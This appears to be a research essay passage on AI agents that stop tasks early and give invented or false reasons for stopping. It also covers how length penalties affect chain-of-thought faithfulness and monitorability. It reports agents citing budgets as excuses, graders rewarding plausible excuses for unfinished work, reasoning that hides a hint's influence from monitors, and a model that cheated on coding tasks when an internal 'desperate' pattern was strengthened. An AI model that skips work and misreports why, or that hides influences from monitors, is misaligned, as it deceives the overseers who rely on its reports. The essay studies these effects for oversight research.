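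If a grader reads the model's explanation for stopping, the wording of that explanation affects the reward. Suppose a grader accepts half-finished work 20% of the time without an explanation, 50% of the time with a plausible excuse, and never when the model admits that it skipped the rest. The excuse then earns the highest average reward, so training favors it over giving no explanation or admitting the omission. Developers can avoid this by scoring the work separately from the explanation or by penalizing false statements.

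Greenblatt also found that agents seemed to use a stated budget as an excuse to finish early, and that even a hint to work quickly could have this effect. He now thinks it helps to set budgets much higher than he would otherwise want. These are one user's impressions, and he didn't compare runs with and without the hints.

A model that has lost its earlier reasoning could invent reasons even if training never rewarded it for doing so. Anthropic's bug removed an agent's record of why it had made its earlier choices. If a user then asked for an explanation, the agent would have to reconstruct one from the remaining text.

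Some of these steps have support, but nobody has traced an invented reason through all of them:

| Step | What is shown | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| The reward shapes the stop and leaves the wording almost free | It follows from the formula when a scorer checks only results and length | That commercial models learned their excuses under such rewards |
| Human text supplies the phrases | Agents use phrases common in human reports, such as "future work" | That models learned from this text to attach them to early stops |
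| A plausible excuse satisfies a grader | Greenblatt saw excuses persuade AI reviewers during use | That excuses also persuaded graders during training |
| The prompt supplies an excuse | Greenblatt reports that agents cited budgets he had given them | That they would have continued without a budget |
| Lost reasoning leads to reconstruction | Anthropic's bug deleted earlier reasoning and made agents forgetful | That these agents invented reasons for stopping |

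### Comparison with people

People also give wrong explanations for what they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favored the one on the far right. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behavior by citing a cause that seems plausible, so an outside observer would give much the same explanation.

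When Greenblatt questioned an agent about its time constraints, it said that it had been looking for an excuse to exit. He considers this answer little more informative than asking another model to read the transcript and explain what happened. The agent could have been guessing at its reasons both when it gave the excuse and when it admitted to looking for one.

But the shoppers explained their choice after making it, whereas a model often writes its reason before it stops. Writing "I am running out of space" can make the model more likely to stop, whatever led it to write that. Training may also have rewarded particular excuses over many attempts at similar tasks. Researchers can also return a model to the point just before it stopped and change one thing, which they could not do with a shopper.

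### Testing a stated reason

Suppose a model with a context window of one million tokens stops a programming job after 120,000 tokens and writes that it is running out of space. The window has room for another 880,000 tokens, so the reason looks invented. The log may show otherwise:

- The harness may have capped the run at 128,000 tokens, in which case the model was right.
- A faulty countdown may have told the model that it had only 8,000 tokens left.
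- The remaining work may need more than 880,000 tokens.
- The harness may have inserted the sentence.

If the log rules all of these out, the statement is false. It may still reflect a false belief, if the model misjudged its remaining room and acted on that estimate.

To find out, the developer can restore the run to a point before the model first mentions space and continue it many times. In half of the continuations, the harness adds a line stating that 880,000 tokens remain. In the other half, it adds a line of similar length about something irrelevant, such as the number of files in the project, because any interruption might change what the model does. The instructions, the effort setting and the actual context window stay the same.

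Suppose 30 of 40 continuations with the irrelevant line stop before the job is done. If only 6 of 40 stop early with the correct count, the model's estimate of the room it had left was probably affecting the stop. If 29 of 40 still stop early, the stated reason probably had little effect. Forty runs of each version could miss a real effect of up to about 20 percentage points, so a small difference would be inconclusive.

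The developer should then vary the number of tokens in the line, since any mention of tokens might simply encourage the model to continue. If the model's estimate of its remaining room affects when it stops, it should stop sooner when the line gives 50,000 tokens than when it gives 500,000. In a separate test, the developer could delete the sentence about space from the original run and let the model continue, to see whether writing the excuse helped cause the stop.

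In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), researchers varied the stated budget of agents that searched for information with a limited number of actions. When the budget was doubled, the agents answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. When a source kept failing, the agents with the doubled budget made about twice as many tool calls but succeeded no more often. The budget determined when they stopped, even though what they had found would have been a better guide. If an agent in this experiment had said it was stopping because it had run out of actions, it would have named the real cause.

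A requested length can have only a partial effect on how long a model reasons. Quadrupling the requested length made Qwen3-8B's reasoning only about 70% longer. If the model had cited the requested length as its reason for stopping, it would have left out a stronger influence, the problem itself.

For the model that stopped at 120,000 tokens, the log and the reruns together distinguish the possible explanations:

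| What the log shows | What moves the stop | Case |
|---|---|---|
| A cap of 128,000 tokens | A higher cap that the model knows about | True report |
| A countdown showing 8,000 tokens left | A corrected countdown | False belief, caused by the harness |
| No cap and no countdown | An accurate count of the remaining tokens | False belief, from the model's own estimate |
| No cap and no countdown | Something other than the stated room | Invented reason |
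| A sentence added by the harness | The threshold in the harness | Inserted reason |

In both false-belief rows, the model's statement that it is running out of space is false but still points to a real cause. The model stops because it has a wrong figure for its space, and correcting the figure keeps it working. Cognition saw a similar effect when it made Sonnet 4.5's context window appear larger. A developer who dismissed the statement because it didn't match the log would have missed a useful fix.

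A model can also explain a stop by citing a fact that is true but played no part in it. After 120,000 tokens, "this session is getting long" is accurate, but the model might have stopped at the same point in a short session because it had just reported a success.

Reruns can mislead when a stop has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the model stops if it estimates that it has few tokens left, and also stops after three failed tests in a row. If both conditions hold at 120,000 tokens, correcting the estimate alone won't change when the model stops, and neither will fixing the tests alone. The developer would have to change both at once to find that each could have ended the run.

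## Whether length training makes explanations less faithful

A model trained to write less may leave out the part of its reasoning that determined its answer. Explaining an influence takes tokens, so a length penalty discourages the explanation unless explaining also helps the model answer correctly. Developers read a model's reasoning partly to catch influences that shouldn't affect its answers, and researchers call the ease of doing this monitorability. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), an OpenAI paper, lists length penalties among the reasons to expect monitorability to decline.

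However, a length penalty doesn't specifically target such explanations. Most experiments train on mathematics problems, which seldom contain an influence worth disclosing, so the training doesn't directly reward or punish disclosure. If it makes explanations less faithful, the effect has to carry over from learning to write shorter solutions to these problems.

### The hint test

A widely used test of faithfulness comes from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025):

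1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches from another answer to the hinted one.
4. Count how many of those cases have reasoning that credits the hint.

If 200 answers switch and the reasoning identifies the hint as a cause in 50 of them, the faithfulness rate is 25%. Because the researchers planted the hint, they know a likely cause of each switch and can compare it with the model's explanation. When an agent stops early, they rarely have a known likely cause to compare with its explanation.

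### Opposite results from some of the same models

Arora and Zanette reported that faithfulness falls as the length penalty gets stronger, but *RL Length Penalty Checkpoints* found that it rises. The paper gave the three small models from its refusal tests about 5,000 questions with various hints. For one of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it used versions that Arora and Zanette had trained, so the two studies reached opposite conclusions from some of the same models.

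The main reason is that they measured faithfulness differently. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so any mention of the hint counted as faithful. The later researchers had a judge model check whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. Suppose a model wrote that the professor favored C but that it should work the problem out independently, and then chose C. The first method would count this reasoning as faithful, and the second would not.

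An invented example shows how one method can find a fall and the other a rise. Suppose 100 answers switch to the hinted option both before and after training:

| | Credits the hint | Only mentions it | Doesn't mention it | Rate by mention | Rate by dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 50 | 30 | 70% | 20% |
| After training | 35 | 15 | 50 | 50% | 35% |

When the later researchers counted mentions instead, their results agreed with Arora and Zanette's, within the 95% confidence intervals, for all but one of the trained versions. They also had to try the hint in several places to get this agreement, because the rates differed considerably between the start, middle and end of the prompt. They put the hint in the middle for most of their own tests, where it changed the most answers.

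Requiring the reasoning to say that the answer depended on the hint comes closer to measuring faithfulness, since reasoning that mentions a hint and then dismisses it misstates why the answer changed. But a mention can still alert a reader that the hint was there. Both results can be right, and a developer who wants to know which inputs to investigate may care more about how often the reasoning mentions the hint, which fell.

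### How much of the rise comes from shorter outputs

Shorter reasoning might already be more faithful, in which case a length penalty would raise the faithfulness rate just by making short outputs more common. To test this on Qwen3-4B, the researchers grouped the original model's outputs by length, measured the faithfulness rate in each group, and calculated what the overall rate would have been if the original model had produced the trained model's mix of lengths.

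Suppose the original model credits the hint in 30% of its short outputs and 10% of its long ones, and produces equal numbers of each, so its overall rate is 20%. If training makes 80% of the outputs short, the change in length alone would raise the rate to 26%. If the trained model's actual rate is 35%, the change in length explains 6 points of the 15-point increase and leaves 9, or 60%, unexplained.

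For the version with the strongest penalty, the real calculation left about 59% of the rise in faithfulness unexplained. Length therefore can't explain the whole rise, and the calculation doesn't prove that it caused the other 41%. The comparison was with the model before any reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's researchers had found that rewarding correct answers without a length penalty improves faithfulness at first, before the improvement levels off. Some of the unexplained rise could therefore come from the mathematics training itself, though faithfulness also rose with the strength of the penalty.

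The researchers looked for a mechanism but didn't find a convincing one. They also warn that the rise in faithfulness might not continue. Medium-length reasoning was the most faithful in every version of the model, so a penalty strong enough to push most outputs below that length could reduce faithfulness again.

### Asking the model afterwards

The researchers also questioned the models about their switched answers, with the reasoning still in the context. They first asked whether the hint had been a significant input into the decision, then asked the model to confirm that it had not relied on the hint. A model that acknowledged the hint both times scored 1, and one that did so once scored 0.5. Asking in both directions kept a general tendency to answer "yes" from raising the score.

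When the original reasoning had mentioned the hint, models trained with a length penalty were more likely to acknowledge using it. This could be because their own reasoning made the hint's role clearer. To test this, the researchers gave the trained model reasoning written by the original model. The trained model was still more likely than the original model to attribute the answer to the hint.

That control strengthens the finding but also changes what it means. A model that judges another model's reasoning is interpreting a text and has no access to the process that produced the choice. The training may have made the model more inclined to attribute an answer to a hint without making it better at reporting the causes of its own answers. Greenblatt had the same doubt about the coding agent that said it had been looking for an excuse to exit.

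### Other kinds of length pressure

In *Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable*, Little (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B to shorten their reasoning. Misleading hints affected the models' answers about as much as before, but a monitor reading the reasoning was less able to tell when a hint had influenced an answer. The models kept most of their accuracy, so a developer who tracked only accuracy and token use would have considered the training a success.

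The difference between mentions and dependence does not easily explain why this result conflicts with the rise in *RL Length Penalty Checkpoints*, because Little also measured whether a monitor could attribute the answer to the hint. The form and strength of the penalty may matter more. In earlier experiments, MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, although their models learned to exploit flaws in the scoring while reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that monitorability declined in simple tasks where they penalized reasoning beyond a fixed length.

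In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of length pressure on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. They trained the models on 2,223 competition mathematics problems with a hard cut-off, Kimi Team's length reward, or L1's instruction to think for a given number of tokens. They tested the L1 models with requests for 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which made 15 combinations of model and setting across the three methods.

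Their measure of faithfulness is whether the reasoning helps somebody predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model decides whether a patient has diabetes. Other models then see that decision and predict the decision for a patient who differs slightly, first without the reasoning and then with it. The score is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

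score = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The original Olmo3-7B's reasoning raised the predictors' accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, a score of 38%. Scores were significantly lower after training in 11 of the 15 combinations, but the amount of shortening was a poor guide to the loss:

| Model and training | Reduction in reasoning length | Faithfulness score | Consistency of answers |
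|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 at 1,000 tokens | About 70% | 38.4% → 21.3% | 91.9% → 84.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, Kimi-style reward | 75% | 32.7% → 23.0% | 89.1% → 84.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, Kimi-style reward | 65% | 29.8% → 33.1% | 90.9% → 90.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, hard cut-off | 42% | 29.8% → 29.6% | 90.9% → 91.3% |
| Olmo3-7B, hard cut-off | 29% | 38.4% → 38.5% | 91.9% → 91.5% |

Consistency is how often repeated answers to the same question match the model's most common answer. Changes in faithfulness correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than in length (0.46). On the diabetes records, the original Olmo3-7B based its diagnoses almost entirely on blood glucose and named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training, with 1,000 tokens requested, it still presented raised glucose as the main risk factor, but it diagnosed diabetes in about half of its answers for patients with slightly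 raised glucose and a quarter of those for patients with normal glucose. Its explanation had hardly changed, but its answers no longer followed it, so its faithfulness score on these records fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

An agent's explanations for stopping could become less reliable in the same way. An agent that used to stop only when its tests passed, and gave that as its reason, might learn to stop at less predictable points but still say it stopped because the tests passed. A search for missing explanations would not detect this change, because the explanation would still be in the agent's reasoning.

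### Whether a monitor can still spot the influence

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured monitorability separately, by adding an influence to the prompt and asking another model to detect its effect from the reasoning alone. They corrected for the fact that an inconsistent model sometimes picks the suggested answer by chance. If a model gives that answer 10% of the time without the suggestion and 50% with it, the suggestion caused at least 80% of the suggested answers. A monitor that flags 60% of the suggested answers then gets a detection score of 0.75 (0.6 divided by 0.8). The researchers reduced this score for false alarms to get a final value between 0 and 1.

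In one set of tests, the prompt included information about the user's views, and the influence was pressure to give an answer the user would like. Monitorability never fell by more than 0.08, although some models' reasoning was up to 70% shorter. Even the shortest reasoning usually began by summarizing the user's profile and then connected the answer to it.

In the other tests, the prompt for a medical question claimed that most colleagues or most doctors favored a particular wrong answer. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but all three lost more than 0.2 when asked to think for only 512 tokens. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The loss depended more on how much the reasoning had shrunk than on its final length. Some models also became easier to mislead. With the Kimi-style reward, a claim about what doctors usually diagnose raised Olmo3-7B's chance of giving the suggested answer by 39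 percentage points, compared with 25 before training.

The influence became harder to see in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the claim, and the monitor judged that the model had ignored it in 40% of its misled answers, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B kept the claim but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument in 37% of its misled answers, up from 11%. For example, it wrote "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". A keyword search would miss this change because the word "colleagues" is still there.

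A different monitor might have detected more. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes evaluations that compare monitors as well as models, to test whether a more capable monitor can extract more information from the same reasoning. A better monitor could detect that a medical argument was built around a colleague's suggestion, but it would have less evidence if the reasoning omitted the suggestion.

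### From hints to reasons for stopping

In the hint test, the model can read the professor's opinion in the prompt, so a faithful explanation only has to mention it. A length penalty changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text. The context may contain no sign that earlier training made the end token or the finish call more likely at this point.

| What affects the stop | Where it is | How an accurate report could arise |
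|---|---|---|
| A stated budget or countdown | In the prompt | The model refers to text it has read |
| An estimate of the remaining room | In the model's processing during the run | The estimate also affects what the model writes about the stop |
| A tendency learned under a length penalty | In the weights | The model detects its own tendency, or repeats what it has read about such training |

The hint results are therefore most useful for assessing explanations that cite a budget or countdown, and much less useful for assessing those that cite a tendency in the weights. Even a correct statement such as "I was trained to be brief" would be weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a model can learn from public articles that developers penalize length and offer this as a likely explanation.

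*RL Length Penalty Checkpoints* warns against extending the hint results too far. The training that made models credit hints more often also produced the version that left out code without any sign of it in its reasoning, so disclosing an outside influence and disclosing skipped work seem to be different habits.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that the reasoning was least useful to predictors where a small change in the case changed the model's answer. In those cases, it made them 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate even before training. After training, it made them a further 3 to 8 points less accurate in 10 of the 15 combinations. This matters to a developer asking why an agent stopped, who needs to know what change would have made it continue.

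Researchers could test explanations of a trained tendency directly by training two versions of an agent, one with a length penalty and one without, and asking both why they stopped. Suppose the penalized version stops early in 60% of runs and the other in 20%. By the same calculation as for the medical suggestions, the penalty caused at least two thirds of the penalized version's early stops. If both versions' explanations mention a lack of space equally often, that explanation doesn't reflect the effect of the penalty. If the penalized version's explanations mention a wish to be concise much more often, they carry at least some information about the cause.

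Such a test would need agents that can handle long tasks. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered testing monitorability in agents, but in preliminary trials even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete the tasks reliably enough.

### Signs of token scarcity inside a model

Researchers can also look for causes in a model's internal activity instead of its words. In April 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team published research on patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts. *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* (2026), a secondhand account, reports that a pattern labeled "desperate" becomes active when the model registers that it is using up its token budget. When the team artificially strengthened the pattern, the model wrote broken code, took shortcuts and tried to cheat on programming tasks, sometimes with no sign of this in its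 wording.

If that account is accurate, a low token count can affect more than what a model writes about its budget. The finding is especially relevant to Sonnet 4.5, which Cognition saw hurrying to finish. But researchers saw the effect when they strengthened the pattern, and it may be smaller at ordinary strength. The account also doesn't connect the pattern to length penalties. A model could learn to associate running low on resources with desperation from human writing alone.

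The account's writer then ran a small informal test of Sonnet 4.5, using 250 requests across five tasks. With room for 8,000 tokens, the model made no errors that it didn't flag. With a hidden limit of 250 tokens, 44% of its answers were wrong or incomplete but contained no language suggesting strain. The writer interprets this as the outward effect of the "desperate" pattern.

Most of the failures under the 250-token limit were probably due to truncation, since the model didn't know about the limit and the system cut off 82% of its answers. When the model was told in the prompt that it had about 500 tokens left, although no such limit applied, it completed every task correctly. Its plans were 35% shorter relative to its code, which suggests that it adjusted to the stated budget without dropping required work.

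Long conversations did cause some failures, but only when the model had to write new code from a specification. After 25 earlier exchanges, it failed every attempt at that task, often because it described its test cases in prose instead of writing them as code. It did not fail this way after 150,000 tokens of unrelated text. The test can't show whether a sense of scarcity played any part, because each combination had only five or ten attempts, scoring relied on pattern matching, and the model's internal activity wasn't measured.

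### Why urgency isn't fatigue

Even if researchers found the "desperate" pattern active whenever a model wrote that it was tired and should continue tomorrow, that statement could still be false. Fatigue means that earlier work has reduced the ability to continue and that rest would restore it, but the pattern, as described, responds to a shrinking budget. A prompt with a tiny budget could trigger it before the model had done any work, and a faulty countdown could trigger it when the model had plenty of tokens left.

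Rest wouldn't help either. If a user closes the session at night and reopens it in the morning, the model has the same weights and the same text in its context. Starting a fresh context can improve its work immediately, because doing so removes text. A model could accurately report that a long context is causing errors, but not that it needs sleep.

The pattern could still be the real cause when a model stops and writes that it is tired. Researchers could test this by weakening the pattern just before the model writes that explanation and seeing whether the model keeps working. If it does, the original stop would have happened because the model had registered a shortage of tokens, and the developer should check the token count before considering the word "tired". If the model stops anyway, the pattern was present but something else caused the stop.
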